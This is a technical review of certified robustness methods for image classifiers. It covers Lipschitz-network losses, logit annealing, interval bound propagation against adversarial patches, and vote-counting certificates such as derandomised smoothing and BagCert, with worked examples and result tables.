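Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) point out in *LiST* that dividing the scores by a temperature *T* turns an *L*-Lipschitz network into an (*L*/*T*)-Lipschitz one. This does not affect a finished network's certified radius, because the margin changes by the same factor, but it strongly affects training. If the correct class leads nine tied rivals by 0.5, its probability at *T* = 1 is only 15%, so cross-entropy still favours a much larger margin. At *T* = 1/32, the same lead gives a probability of almost 100%, so training concentrates on images that the network still gets wrong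 or barely gets right. This helps clean accuracy but leaves most margins small.

Chiron and colleagues trained the same architecture on CIFAR-10 with several fixed values of *L*, which amounts to varying the temperature. The results, averaged over three runs, were:

| *L* | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at 36/255 | Accuracy under attack at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 47.5% |
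| 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 51.8% |
| 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 46.1% |
| 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 41.9% |
| 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% | 32.8% |

As *L* increases from 4, clean accuracy rises and certified accuracy falls. At *L* = 1, the constraint is so tight that the network does worse than at *L* = 4 on all three measures, so a stricter bound does not always certify more images. In the last row, the certificate covers fewer than 1% of images at 36/255, but the network still classified a third of all images correctly under attacks more than three times that size, which shows how conservative the certificate can be. Under the same attacks, the accuracy of an ordinary network of similar design fell from 93.0% to 0.3%.

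The offset has a similar effect. LiST, the method that Chiron and colleagues propose, adjusts *L* during training until the network's probabilities match how often it is right. With no offset, *L* settled at about 35, and the network had a clean accuracy of 86.6% and a certified accuracy of 34.5% at 36/255. With an offset of 3, clean accuracy was 76.9% and certified accuracy was 63.1%. The comparison does not isolate the offset, because *L* adapts to it. The 34.5% figure is also in some doubt, since another table in the paper gives 25.8% for what appears to be the same setting.

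The network with the offset ended up very close to the one with a fixed *L* of 4, which had 78.2% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy. In this experiment, adjusting the offset or the Lipschitz constant gave roughly the same trade-off between the two accuracies.

Networks of different designs show the same trade-off between clean and certified accuracy at larger radii. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists CIFAR-10 results for networks trained without generated images. The AOL network, whose designers introduced the loss with both constants, has the highest certified accuracy at 108/255 (49.0%) but a clean accuracy of only 71.6%. LiResNet reaches 81.0% on clean images and 42.9% at 108/255. These two networks also differ in architecture, so the loss explains only part of the difference.

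### Logit annealing

If certificates need large margins, one option is to reward every increase in the margin. Certificate regularisation does this by subtracting γ × max(*m*, 0) from the cross-entropy, where γ is a positive constant. Lai and colleagues object that the gradient jumps when an image goes from misclassified to correctly classified. The reward per unit of margin also stays the same however large the margin is, so images with large margins can dominate training at the expense of the others.

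Lai and colleagues mainly argue that a Lipschitz network cannot give every image a large margin. They rearrange a known generalisation bound for classifiers to get a lower limit on the average ramp loss over the training images. With high probability, this average is at least the error rate on new images, minus a small term for the sample size and a term that measures how flexible the network is. A small Lipschitz constant limits that flexibility, so the ramp loss cannot fall far below the error rate. The bound does not show which images should have the larger margins. In one experiment, no training image had a margin above 2.0, even when they increased the reward γ, which is consistent with the total margin across images being limited.

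Their logit annealing loss ("logit" is another word for a class score) therefore reduces the pressure on images that are already safe:

−*T* × (1 − *p*)^β × log *p*.

Here *p* is the probability of the correct class after applying the offset and the temperature, and β is a constant unrelated to the β in MMA training. The loss is the cross-entropy loss with offset and temperature, multiplied by (1 − *p*)^β. With β = 5, which Lai and colleagues chose, this factor is 0.59 at *p* = 0.1, 0.03 at *p* = 0.5 and 0.00001 at *p* = 0.9. An image whose correct class leads by a wide margin therefore has almost no influence on training, which leaves more of the network's limited capacity for the other images.

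Lai and colleagues compared this loss with plain cross-entropy on the same ten-layer Lipschitz network. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet, and CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes.

| Test set | Loss | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 77.5% | 62.1% | 44.8% | 29.2% |
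| CIFAR-10 | Logit annealing | 76.9% | 63.4% | 47.2% | 32.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 48.5% | 34.1% | 22.6% | 14.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Logit annealing | 48.6% | 35.4% | 24.5% | 16.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Cross-entropy | 38.0% | 26.3% | 17.0% | 10.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Logit annealing | 39.4% | 28.1% | 18.2% | 11.6% |

Certified accuracy rose by 1.2 to 3.4 percentage points, and clean accuracy fell only on CIFAR-10, by 0.6 points. On ImageNet, adding logit annealing to LiResNet raised certified accuracy at 108/255 from 16.9% to 18.7% and clean accuracy from 47.3% to 47.8%. Logit annealing also did better than certificate regularisation on CIFAR-100, where the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with certificate regularisation and 0.284 with logit annealing.

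Logit annealing can also lower certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 without generated training images, it reduced the certified accuracy of a medium-sized version of BRONet, Lai and colleagues' own network, from 42.7% to 40.7% at radius 108/255, while clean accuracy rose from 80.5% to 81.2%. For the large version, certified accuracy at 108/255 fell from 43.0% to 42.5%. In these cases the loss traded certified accuracy at the largest radius for accuracy at smaller ones, as one would expect from a loss that stops enlarging the biggest margins.

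It is also unclear how much of the gain over cross-entropy comes from the annealing, because the new loss adds the offset and the temperature too. When Lai and colleagues varied β from 1 to 7 on CIFAR-100, certified accuracy changed by less than half a point at 36/255 and 72/255. At 108/255 it fell from 17.2% to 16.1% as β grew. They do not report a result for β = 0, which would have removed the annealing but kept the offset and the temperature. Those two may well account for most of the improvement.

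Brau and colleagues conclude that losses for Lipschitz networks act as "allocation policies for a fixed margin budget". In other words, the architecture and the constraint limit the total margin, and the loss determines each image's share. This fits the evidence from both papers. Changing the offset or the Lipschitz constant can move certified accuracy by tens of points, but the gains mostly come with lower clean accuracy. Improvements that barely reduce clean accuracy are much smaller, usually one to three points.

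More training data seems to help more than a better loss. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 measurement in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. In Lai and colleagues' experiments, LiResNet reached 42.9% at 108/255 on the ordinary CIFAR-10 training set and 53.1% with four million generated images added. Some other training settings also changed between the two runs. Switching to logit annealing on the enlarged set added another 1.1 points.

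### Why patches need a different bound

A 5-by-5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image covers 75 colour values, and the attacker can change each by up to 1. The patch can therefore move the image by up to √75, or about 8.7, which is twenty times the largest of the three usual test radii. To certify an image at that distance, a network with *L* = 1 would need a margin of more than 12, but the largest training margins that Lai and colleagues observed were about 2. Even if the covered pixels were all mid-grey, so that each value could change by only 0.5, the network would need a margin of about 6.

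A patch leaves every pixel outside its region unchanged. If a classifier adds up local scores, each computed from a small part of the image, the patch can affect only the scores whose part of the image it overlaps. If each score also has a fixed range, the patch can reduce the correct class's lead by only a limited amount, however extreme its pixels are. A certificate against patches can therefore depend on how many scores the attacker can change instead of how much the image changes.

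## How can interval bounds certify and train against patches?

Chiang and colleagues based their certified defence on interval bounds, which other researchers had developed for attackers who change every pixel slightly. For a fixed patch location, each colour value inside the patch starts with a range of 0 to 1, and each value outside it is fixed. Interval bound propagation then carries these ranges through the network layer by layer.

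### From pixel ranges to a margin

Most layers of an image classifier compute weighted sums. Suppose a neuron, which is a single unit of such a layer, computes Σ *w*_j *z*_j + *b* from inputs *z*_j with known ranges. Let μ_j be the centre of an input's range and *r*_j its radius, which is half the distance between its ends. The range of the sum then has

centre Σ *w*_j μ_j + *b* and radius Σ |*w*_j| *r*_j.

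The absolute values account for the worst case, in which every input is at whichever end of its range pushes the sum furthest. The next step is usually a ReLU, which computes max(0, *z*). Its output never falls when *z* rises, so applying it to both ends of a range gives the new range.

As an example, take a stop sign in an image of only two pixels. The patch covers one pixel, whose brightness *p* can be anything from 0 to 1. The other has a fixed brightness *q* = 0.6. The network has two neurons,

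*h*₁ = max(0, *q* + *p*) and *h*₂ = max(0, *q* − *p*).

The range of *p* has centre 0.5 and radius 0.5. The sum *q* + *p* has centre 1.1 and radius 0.5, so *h*₁ lies between 0.6 and 1.6. The difference *q* − *p* has centre 0.1 and the same radius, so it lies between −0.4 and 0.6. After the ReLU, *h*₂ lies between 0 and 0.6.

Let the scores be 2*h*₁ + *h*₂ for "stop", *h*₁ + 0.8 for "yield" and *h*₂ for "speed limit". The score for "stop" is at least 1.2 and the score for "yield" is at most 2.4, so "stop" leads "yield" by at least 1.2 − 2.4 = −1.2. Chiang and colleagues get a tighter bound by subtracting the scores before they substitute the ranges of *h*₁ and *h*₂. The lead over "yield" is *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 0.8, which is at least 0.6 + 0 − 0.8 = −0.2. The lead over "speed limit" is 2*h*₁, which is at least 1.2.

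The first of these limits is negative, so the image gets no certificate, even though no patch can change the answer. The sum *h*₁ + *h*₂ is 1.2 when *p* is at most 0.6 and higher when *p* is larger, so "stop" always leads "yield" by at least 0.4. The interval bound is too low because it combines the smallest *h*₁, which needs a black pixel, with the smallest *h*₂, which needs a bright one. Interval bounds don't account for both neurons having the same pixel as input.

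### Every location, and a loss to match

A certificate has to hold wherever the attacker puts the patch, so Chiang and colleagues repeat the calculation for each allowed location *l*. For every wrong class *c*, they keep the smallest result:

*m*_low(*c*) = the minimum over all *l* of the lower bound on *m*(*c*) for a patch at *l*.

If *m*_low(*c*) is positive for every wrong class, the image is certified. Other patch shapes only require a different set of locations. The best large network trained only against 5-by-5 squares. Its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 30.3% against those squares, 29.0% against straight lines of 25 pixels, and 25.1% against the worst of several rectangles, some slightly larger than 25 pixels.

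For training, Chiang and colleagues apply cross-entropy to the negated bounds. In place of the scores, they insert −*m*_low(*c*) for each wrong class and 0 for the correct one. The loss is then

log( 1 + Σ exp(−*m*_low(*c*)) ).

This is ordinary cross-entropy with each lead *m*(*c*) replaced by its certified lower bound, so it is a soft margin loss on a certified margin. It is never smaller than the cross-entropy under the worst allowed patch. An image without a certificate has at least one bound that is zero or negative, so the sum is at least 1 and the loss is at least log 2 (about 0.69). The share of training images without a certificate is therefore at most the average loss divided by log 2. Unlike the count of certified images, this loss has a usable gradient.

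In the example, the bounds of −0.2 and 1.2 give a loss of 0.93. The converse of the rule doesn't hold, because an image can be certified at a higher loss than 0.93. For example, an image with nine rivals and a bound of 0.1 for each is certified at a loss of 2.2.

Minimising this loss from the start is unstable, so Chiang and colleagues begin with zero-width ranges and widen them gradually, reaching full width after 121 of 200 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set.

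### 784 passes for every image

A 5-by-5 patch can occupy 784 positions in a CIFAR-10 image, so certifying one image takes 784 interval calculations. That is practical once per test image but very slow at every training step. Chiang and colleagues estimated that their large network, with five convolutional layers and 17 million parameters, would need about 360 hours to train this way.

The simplest remedy is to train on a few random patch locations at each step. Certifying the finished network still checks all 784 locations, so the certificates remain valid. Guided training adds a second network that predicts the bound for every location and class, and uses the predictions to pick one location per class. The table below gives results on CIFAR-10 with 5-by-5 patches, with the first five rows averaged over three small networks.

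| Training locations per step | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 784 | 33.5% | 22.0% | 45.8 |
| 1 random | 43.6% | 6.1% | 0.6 |
| 5 random | 39.0% | 14.6% | 0.7 |
| 10 random | 38.8% | 18.6% | 0.8 |
| 10 guided | 37.9% | 18.8% | 3.7 |
| 20 random, large network | 47.8% | 30.3% | 15.4 |

Training on ten random patch locations lowered certified accuracy by 3.4 points and cut training time by a factor of 57. Training with a single random location lowers the loss for an average location, but a certificate depends on the worst one. Ten locations approximate that worst case better because the loss uses the worst of the ten. With one random location, a fully connected network certified 0.1% of test images and a four-layer convolutional network certified 11.0%, probably because convolutional layers use the same weights everywhere in the image, so what they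 learn from a patch in one place partly carries over to others.

The time saved by training on fewer locations outweighed the lost accuracy, because it made the large network practical to train. The best small network, trained on all locations, had a certified accuracy of 24.9%, over five points below the large one. The case for guided training is weaker. Chiang and colleagues report that it consistently beat random training by a slim margin, but on the large network with 5-by-5 patches, 20 guided locations gave 29.6% in 23.8 hours. Training with 20 random locations gave a higher certified accuracy in 15.4 hours.

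They also tried merging the ranges of neighbouring patches inside the network, so that later layers had fewer cases to process. This saved much less time than using random locations. *Robustness Verification against Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (2026) proposed verifying a network without checking each location separately. It treats the patch as a change confined to one group of pixels and solves a relaxed optimisation problem. This addresses the computation needed for certification, not for training.

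### Why accuracy stayed low

The large network reaches about 89% clean accuracy with normal training, and training for certificates lowered this by about 41 points. Fewer than a third of test images had a certificate even after this training, although the loss matched the proof.

After training, loose bounds explain only a small part of the low certified accuracy. Under a standard gradient attack, the best small network classified 29.1% of images correctly, only about four points more than it certified. Images that are robust but lack a certificate can account for at most those four points. The bigger problem is that the network had become a poor classifier.

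*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) explains how the two problems are connected. It measures tightness, the width of the smallest range that contains all possible outputs divided by the width of the range that interval propagation produces. A tightness of 1 means that the interval bounds are exact. In a two-layer linear network with random weights and 500 hidden neurons, tightness is about 0.056, so the calculated ranges are about 18 times too wide. Tightness also falls exponentially as layers are added. Training with interval bounds has to make the bounds tighter, which it can do only by restricting the weights.

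In two layers without ReLUs, an input pixel influences an output through every neuron in between, and each path contributes the product of its two weights. Mao and colleagues prove that the interval bounds are exact if and only if, for each pixel and each output, none of these products have opposite signs. In the stop sign example, the patched pixel affects the lead over "yield" with a product of +1 through the first neuron and −1 through the second. Changing the second neuron to max(0, *q* + *p*) makes both products +1 and raises the interval bound from −0.2 to 0.4, which is now the true minimum. This certifies the image, but both neurons now compute the same thing, so the network can no longer compare the two pixels.

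The restriction is severe in larger networks too. If a network has *d* inputs and *d* outputs, its combined weights form a table with *d*² entries, and exact bounds leave the signs of only 2*d* − 1 entries free. For *d* = 10, that is 19 signs out of 100. Mao and colleagues studied attackers who change every pixel slightly, but the condition also applies to patches, since patches at all locations together cover every pixel.

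Their experiments on CIFAR-10 show the drawback. SABR, a later method, calculates ranges only for a small box of images around one that an attack has found, not for every image the attacker could produce. The radius in the table is the largest change allowed to each colour value.

| Training method | Radius | Clean accuracy | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 2/255 | 81.2% | 0.001 | not reported |
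| SABR | 2/255 | 75.6% | 0.182 | 57.7% |
| Interval bounds | 2/255 | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% |
| Adversarial training | 8/255 | 69.3% | 0.007 | not reported |
| SABR | 8/255 | 48.2% | 0.950 | 31.2% |
| Interval bounds | 8/255 | 42.2% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

Clean accuracy falls as tightness rises. At 2/255, SABR also certifies more images than interval training does, even though its loss is not an upper bound on the worst case. A loss that matches an interval certificate is therefore not always the best one to train with, though this depends on the verifier. Chiang and colleagues certified with interval bounds, while Mao and colleagues certified the trained networks with a slower, more precise method that can prove robustness where interval bounds alone would fail.

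### Tighter bounds can train worse

Although interval bounds are loose, basing the loss on tighter bounds does not reliably certify more images. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, tested four tighter methods and found that none consistently beat intervals. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a convolutional network trained with interval bounds certified 86.8% of images, while the same network trained with CROWN, a much tighter method, certified 70.2%. With perfect optimisation, a tighter method would do at least as well as intervals.

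Jovanović and colleagues argue that tighter bounds are harder to optimize with gradient descent. CROWN replaces each ReLU whose input might be positive or negative with straight lines, and chooses the lower line by whether the input's range extends further above or below zero. A tiny change in a weight can flip that choice. In their three-layer example, CROWN's lower bound on an output drops from 1 to 0 as a single weight passes zero. Other tight methods avoid such jumps, but their bounds are complicated functions of the weights, on which gradient descent easily gets stuck. Interval bounds change continuously with the weights and are piecewise linear in those of the first layer. Jovanović and colleagues also tried to fix the tighter methods, but improving one property often worsened another, and no variant beat interval bounds.

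*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) gives a one-dimensional data set of three points for which interval bounds cannot prove any feed-forward ReLU network completely robust. However, Jovanović and colleagues cite a proof by Baader and colleagues that networks with interval certificates can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. Good networks with such certificates should therefore exist for most practical purposes, and finding them by training is the harder problem.

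Interval bounds nevertheless remain at the core of all recent leading methods of certified training, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026). In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos tuned several of these methods equally carefully on CIFAR-10. At 2/255, the newer methods were clearly better. One SABR network had a clean accuracy of 80.2% and a certified accuracy of 64.4%, compared with 69.2% and 56.0% for plain interval training. At 8/255, certified accuracy was 35.4% for plain interval training and 35.3% for MTL-IBP, which mixes the interval loss with the loss on attacked images. All these figures are somewhat too high because Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on the test images, as is customary in the field.

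They also found that plain interval training had been poorly tuned, and that it did better when the ordinary loss on clean images kept more weight during training. Chiang and colleagues had left that loss out because it did not raise certified accuracy, so a different mix of losses might have given them higher clean accuracy.

The gains at 2/255 probably would not carry over to patches. Inside a patch, each colour value has a range of radius 0.5, about 16 times 8/255. For the neurons a patch reaches directly, the problem therefore looks more like the large-radius case, where certified accuracy has barely changed. Chiang and colleagues thought their defence was unlikely to scale to ImageNet. Certificates that count the scores a patch can affect avoid these wide ranges.

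## When does a lead in votes survive any patch?

Suppose a classifier makes a separate prediction from each of many small parts of an image and returns the most common prediction. Each prediction is a vote, and a patch can change only the votes from parts it overlaps. If the correct class leads by enough votes, no patch can overturn the result.

A lead survives any patch if it is more than twice the number of votes the patch can reach. Suppose a patch can reach four votes, all of them for the correct class. The attacker can switch all four to one rival, which reduces the lead by eight because the correct class loses four votes and the rival gains four. A lead of nine therefore survives every such patch, while a lead of eight can at worst become a tie. The number of reachable votes depends only on which pixels each vote uses, so the argument holds for any weights and needs no interval bounds.

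### Voting on mostly hidden images

*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) builds a defence on this idea. The defence makes copies of the image, called ablations, that each show only one square block or one column of pixels. A single network, the base classifier, classifies every ablation, and the class with the most votes is the final answer.

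They started from their own earlier defence against attackers who can change a limited number of pixels anywhere in the image. Each vote in that defence uses pixels scattered at random. This works badly against patches, because scattered pixels are more likely than a block of pixels to include at least one from the patch. In an 8-by-8 image with a 3-by-3 patch, four scattered pixels hit the patch 46% of the time, while a 2-by-2 block overlaps it in only 16 of 64 possible positions, or 25%. On CIFAR-10 with 5-by-5 patches, the scattered version never certified more than 13.3% of images.

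Blocks and columns also make it possible to count every vote. There are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to pick 45 pixels from a 784-pixel image of a digit, so the earlier defence had to estimate each class's share of the votes from a random sample. A 32-by-32 image has only 1,024 blocks of a given size and 32 columns of a given width, if they can wrap around the edges. Levine and Feizi classify all of them, so they call the method derandomised smoothing. With columns on CIFAR-10, replacing the sample with a full count raised certified accuracy from 50.4% to 57.4%.

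### Two theorems about counting

In this section, *m* is the width of the patch and *s* is the width of the visible block or column. If the patch starts at pixel column *i*, it covers columns *i* to *i* + *m* − 1. A visible column of width *s* overlaps it exactly when it starts between *i* − *s* + 1 and *i* + *m* − 1, which gives *m* + *s* − 1 starting positions. A block has to overlap the patch both horizontally and vertically, so a patch touches (*m* + *s* − 1)² blocks.

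Let *n*(*c*) be the number of votes for class *c*, and let *N* be the number of ablations a patch touches. The classes are numbered, and in a tie the class with the lower number wins. Theorem 1 covers blocks, with *N* = (*m* + *s* − 1)², and Theorem 2 covers columns, with *N* = *m* + *s* − 1. Both state that no patch can change the answer *c* if, for every other class *c*′,

*n*(*c*) ≥ *n*(*c*′) + 2*N* + *e*,

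where *e* is 1 if *c*′ has the lower number, and 0 otherwise.

A patch can change the vote count of any class by at most *N*. After the attack, *c* therefore has at least *n*(*c*) − *N* votes and *c*′ has at most *n*(*c*′) + *N*, so *c* leads by at least *n*(*c*) − *n*(*c*′) − 2*N*. Ties go to the class with the lower class number. If that is *c*, a remaining lead of zero is enough. Otherwise *c* needs a lead of at least one vote, and *e* adds this vote to the required margin.

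For a 5-by-5 patch on CIFAR-10 and columns 4 pixels wide, *N* = 5 + 4 − 1 = 8. For example, a patch that covers pixel columns 10 to 14 touches the eight visible columns that start at positions 7 to 14. The correct class therefore needs a lead of 16 out of 32 votes, or 17 if the rival wins ties. CIFAR-10 numbers its classes alphabetically, so "cat" wins ties against "dog". If an image of a cat gets 22 votes for "cat", 6 for "dog" and 4 for other classes, the worst patch moves eight votes from "cat" to "dog". This leaves a 14 to 14 tie, and the answer is still "cat". If an image of a dog gets 22 votes for "dog" and 6 for "cat", the same attack also produces a tie, which changes the answer to "cat". With 23 votes for "dog" and 6 for "cat", the answer would remain "dog".

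*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021), a later paper that uses transformers as voters, leaves out the tie rule and always requires a lead of more than 2*N*.

Both theorems in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) are "simple counting arguments", as one referee complained in NeurIPS's published reviews. This simplicity is also an advantage for a certificate, because a short count leaves less room for errors than a long numerical calculation.

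### How wide should a column be?

A wider column contains more of the object, so the network's votes are more accurate. It also overlaps more patch positions, so certification requires a larger lead. Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10 validation images with 5-by-5 patches. The table adds the number of votes touched and the lead needed, according to Theorem 2.

| Column width | Votes touched, of 32 | Lead needed (without tie rule) | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
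|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 72.6% | 50.9% |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 77.7% | 54.1% |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 84.0% | 58.1% |
| 8 | 12 | 24 | 90.7% | 52.9% |
| 11 | 15 | 30 | 92.3% | 45.1% |

Even at a width of 11, where the correct class has to win almost unanimously, nearly half of the images get a certificate, because the votes on a clear photograph often agree.

The best block width was about 12. A patch then touches 16² = 256 of 1,024 blocks, so the correct class needs a lead of half the votes, the same share as with columns of width 4. Certified accuracy was also similar, at 55.7%, but classifying and certifying 5,000 images took 851 seconds with blocks, compared with 31 seconds with columns.

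On the test set, the best column classifier reached 57.6% certified and 83.8% clean accuracy after 2.5 GPU hours of training. That is almost twice the certified accuracy of Chiang and colleagues' best interval-bound network, in about a sixth of the training time. On handwritten digits, however, interval bounds certified more images, 60.4% compared with 52.4%. Derandomised smoothing also worked on ImageNet, where interval bounds were infeasible, but it reached only 13.9% certified and 44.6% clean accuracy for patches 42 pixels wide in images of 299 by 299 pixels. Columns remain a common baseline, and Zhou and colleagues compared MRCert with a column-voting defence in 2026.

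The column certificate is weak against wide, short patches, a problem that tests with square patches don't reveal. A strip 24 pixels wide and one pixel high touches 24 + 4 − 1 = 27 of the 32 columns. The correct class would need a lead of 54, but it can't have more than 32 votes. When Metzen and Yatsura tested column voting against such strips and against patches of 12 by 2 pixels, certified accuracy fell close to zero. Block voting is less vulnerable, because with a block width of 12 the strip touches 384 of 1,024 blocks, and a lead of 768 is at least possible. An attacker has no reason to prefer squares, so a defender who uses columns is relying on the attacker not to choose a wide, short patch.

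### Training the voters one at a time

Levine and Feizi train the base classifier on ablations. For each batch of training images, they pick one random position, hide everything outside the block or column at that position, and update the weights as they would for an ordinary classifier. Extra colour channels mark the hidden pixels so the network can distinguish them from black ones. Levine and Feizi don't name their loss, but the network outputs the kind of probabilities normally trained with cross-entropy.

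The network votes for every class whose probability exceeds a threshold, usually 0.3. It can therefore abstain on an uninformative ablation or vote for several classes. The theorems still hold because a patch changes each class's count by at most *N*. On handwritten digits, the threshold raised certified accuracy from 22.2% to 53.2%, probably because many ablations of a digit are completely black. On CIFAR-10, it added less than one percentage point.

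Metzen and Yatsura object that this training is disconnected from the certificate. The loss is computed for each ablation separately, regardless of the other votes on the same image. A wrong vote therefore matters as much on an image with 31 correct votes as on one that is a single vote short of its certificate. More accurate votes tend to produce larger leads, which is why the method works, but training doesn't concentrate on the images that one more correct vote would certify.

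### All the votes in one pass

Derandomised smoothing runs the network once per ablation, so block voting needs 1,024 runs for one CIFAR-10 image. BagCert gets a full map of votes from a single run on the unmodified image, because each output of its network depends on only a small part of the image, called the output's receptive field.

In a convolutional network, each layer computes its outputs from small windows of the previous layer. A 3-by-3 window extends the receptive field by one pixel on every side, while a 1-by-1 window leaves it unchanged. Metzen and Yatsura replace most of the 3-by-3 windows in a standard network with 1-by-1 windows. With three layers of 3-by-3 windows left, each output has a receptive field of 7 by 7 pixels.

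For CIFAR-10, the output is a map of 32 by 32 locations with ten numbers at each, one per class. A final step replaces every negative number with 0 and every other number with 1. Without this step, a patch could make a few numbers so large that they outweighed all the others. The result for class *c* at location (*i*, *j*) is the region score *v*(*i*, *j*, *c*). As in derandomised smoothing, a location can vote for several classes or for none.

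The affected region *R*(*l*) is the set of output locations that a patch at *l* could influence for some image, patch content and weights. These are the locations whose receptive fields overlap the patch. If the receptive field has an odd width *r*, these are the locations within (*r* − 1)/2 pixels of some patch pixel, both horizontally and vertically.

A 7-by-7 receptive field reaches three pixels in each direction, so a 5-by-5 patch affects a square with 5 + 3 + 3 = 11 locations on each side. That is 121 of the 1,024 locations, or 11.8%. When the patch is in a corner of the image, part of this square lies outside the map, and the patch affects only 8 by 8 = 64 locations.

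Some networks compute outputs only at every *d*-th pixel. *DetectorGuard* (2021), a paper on protecting object detectors, gives the general limit on affected outputs per side as (*m* + *r* − 1)/*d*, rounded up. BagCert's ImageNet network computes an output at every fourth pixel in each direction. With a receptive field of 17 pixels and a patch 32 pixels wide, the limit is 48/4 = 12 outputs per side, so the patch can affect at most 144 of the 3,136 output locations.

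### Three conditions for a certificate

Metzen and Yatsura derive their certificates from a worst-case score map. For an image with correct class *y* and a patch location *l*, they keep all region scores outside *R*(*l*). Inside *R*(*l*), they set the score of *y* to 0 and the score of every other class to 1. An attacker can't do better, because region scores always lie between 0 and 1.

The classifier then uses a function *g* to combine the region scores of each class into one class score. The proof requires only that *g* is monotone, meaning that raising a region score never lowers the class score. The simplest example is the sum of the region scores.

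**Condition 3.1.** For every allowed location *l* and every wrong class *c*, *y* has a higher class score than *c* on the worst-case map.

To prove that this is enough, take any patch at any allowed location *l* and compare the resulting map with the worst-case map for *l*. Outside *R*(*l*), the two maps are the same. Inside, the real scores for *y* are at least 0 and those for *c* are at most 1, so *y* scores at least as high as in the worst case and *c* scores no higher. Because *g* is monotone, the same holds for the class scores. If *y* beats *c* on the worst-case map, it also beats *c* under the real attack.

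When *g* is a sum, the condition can be checked by counting votes. Let δ(*i*, *j*, *c*) = *v*(*i*, *j*, *y*) − *v*(*i*, *j*, *c*) be the local lead of the correct class over *c*, which is −1, 0 or 1. On the worst-case map, every location in *R*(*l*) has a local lead of −1, so the total lead is the sum of δ outside *R*(*l*) minus |*R*(*l*)|, the number of locations in *R*(*l*). The correct class wins if this total is positive.

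**Condition 3.2.** For every allowed location *l* and every wrong class *c*, the sum of δ(*i*, *j*, *c*) over all locations outside *R*(*l*) is greater than |*R*(*l*)|.

Condition 3.2 requires recounting the votes for every patch location. A simpler test compares the lead on the original image with a single number. Let *R*_max be the size of the largest affected region.

**Condition 3.3.** For every wrong class *c*, the sum of δ(*i*, *j*, *c*) over all locations is greater than 2*R*_max.

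Condition 3.3 implies Condition 3.2. Each local lead is at most 1, so the locations inside *R*(*l*) contribute at most |*R*(*l*)| ≤ *R*_max to the total. If the total is greater than 2*R*_max, the locations outside *R*(*l*) must contribute more than *R*_max, which is at least |*R*(*l*)|, so Condition 3.2 holds.

Condition 3.3 is Levine and Feizi's rule without the allowance for ties. For 5-by-5 patches and a 7-by-7 receptive field, *R*_max is 121, so the correct class must lead by more than 242 votes, or about 24% of all locations.

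### A recount needs a smaller lead

An image can meet Condition 3.2 without meeting Condition 3.3. Metzen and Yatsura give an example with two classes, a one-dimensional image and only one possible patch location. The correct class leads by 5 votes overall, and the patch affects three locations. Condition 3.3 requires a lead of more than 6, so it doesn't certify the image. Outside the affected locations, the correct class leads by 4 votes. Even if all three affected locations vote for the rival, the correct class still wins by 4 − 3 = 1 vote, so Condition 3.2 certifies the image.

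The two conditions differ because an attacker can't take votes from the correct class at locations that didn't vote for it. Condition 3.2 is equivalent to requiring that the total lead exceed |*R*(*l*)| plus the lead inside *R*(*l*). If every location in the affected region votes for the correct class and not for the rival, the lead inside is |*R*(*l*)|, so the total lead must exceed 2|*R*(*l*)|. If the patch covers sky where the votes are evenly split, the lead inside is zero, so the total lead only has to exceed |*R*(*l*)|. In the example, the three locations had a combined lead of 1, so the threshold was 4 instead of 6.

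The recount also uses the actual size of each affected region. Suppose the attacker may choose any rectangle of 24 pixels. A 24 by 1 strip affects the most locations, up to 30 × 7 = 210, so Condition 3.3 requires a lead of more than 420 against every patch, even a 6 by 4 patch, which affects at most 12 × 10 = 120 locations.

Metzen and Yatsura report that Condition 3.2 raises the same network's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by roughly three percentage points. Clean accuracy stays the same because the network's answers do not change. They call Condition 3.3 "strictly weaker", meaning it certifies fewer images.

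A recount can still fail because of a single patch location. In *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) give an example with five votes in a row, four for "panda" and the last for "cat", and a patch that can reach two neighbouring votes. If the patch reaches the last two, "panda" keeps three votes and "cat" gets at most two. If it reaches the first two, "panda" keeps two and "cat" can get three. The image therefore gets no certificate, even though a patch on the last two votes could not change the answer.

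One way around this is to combine several voting classifiers. *A Majority Invariant Approach to Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2023) trains one classifier on rows, one on columns and one on blocks, and returns the majority answer. Because a patch is in the same place for all three, the majority is safe if at least two classifiers provably keep the correct answer at each location. These can be different pairs at different locations, so the majority can be safe even if each classifier fails somewhere. On CIFAR-10 with 5-by-5 patches, the benefit was mostly in clean accuracy, which was 88.1%, compared with 84.2% for derandomised smoothing in the same study. Certified accuracy was 57.8%, compared with 57.1%.

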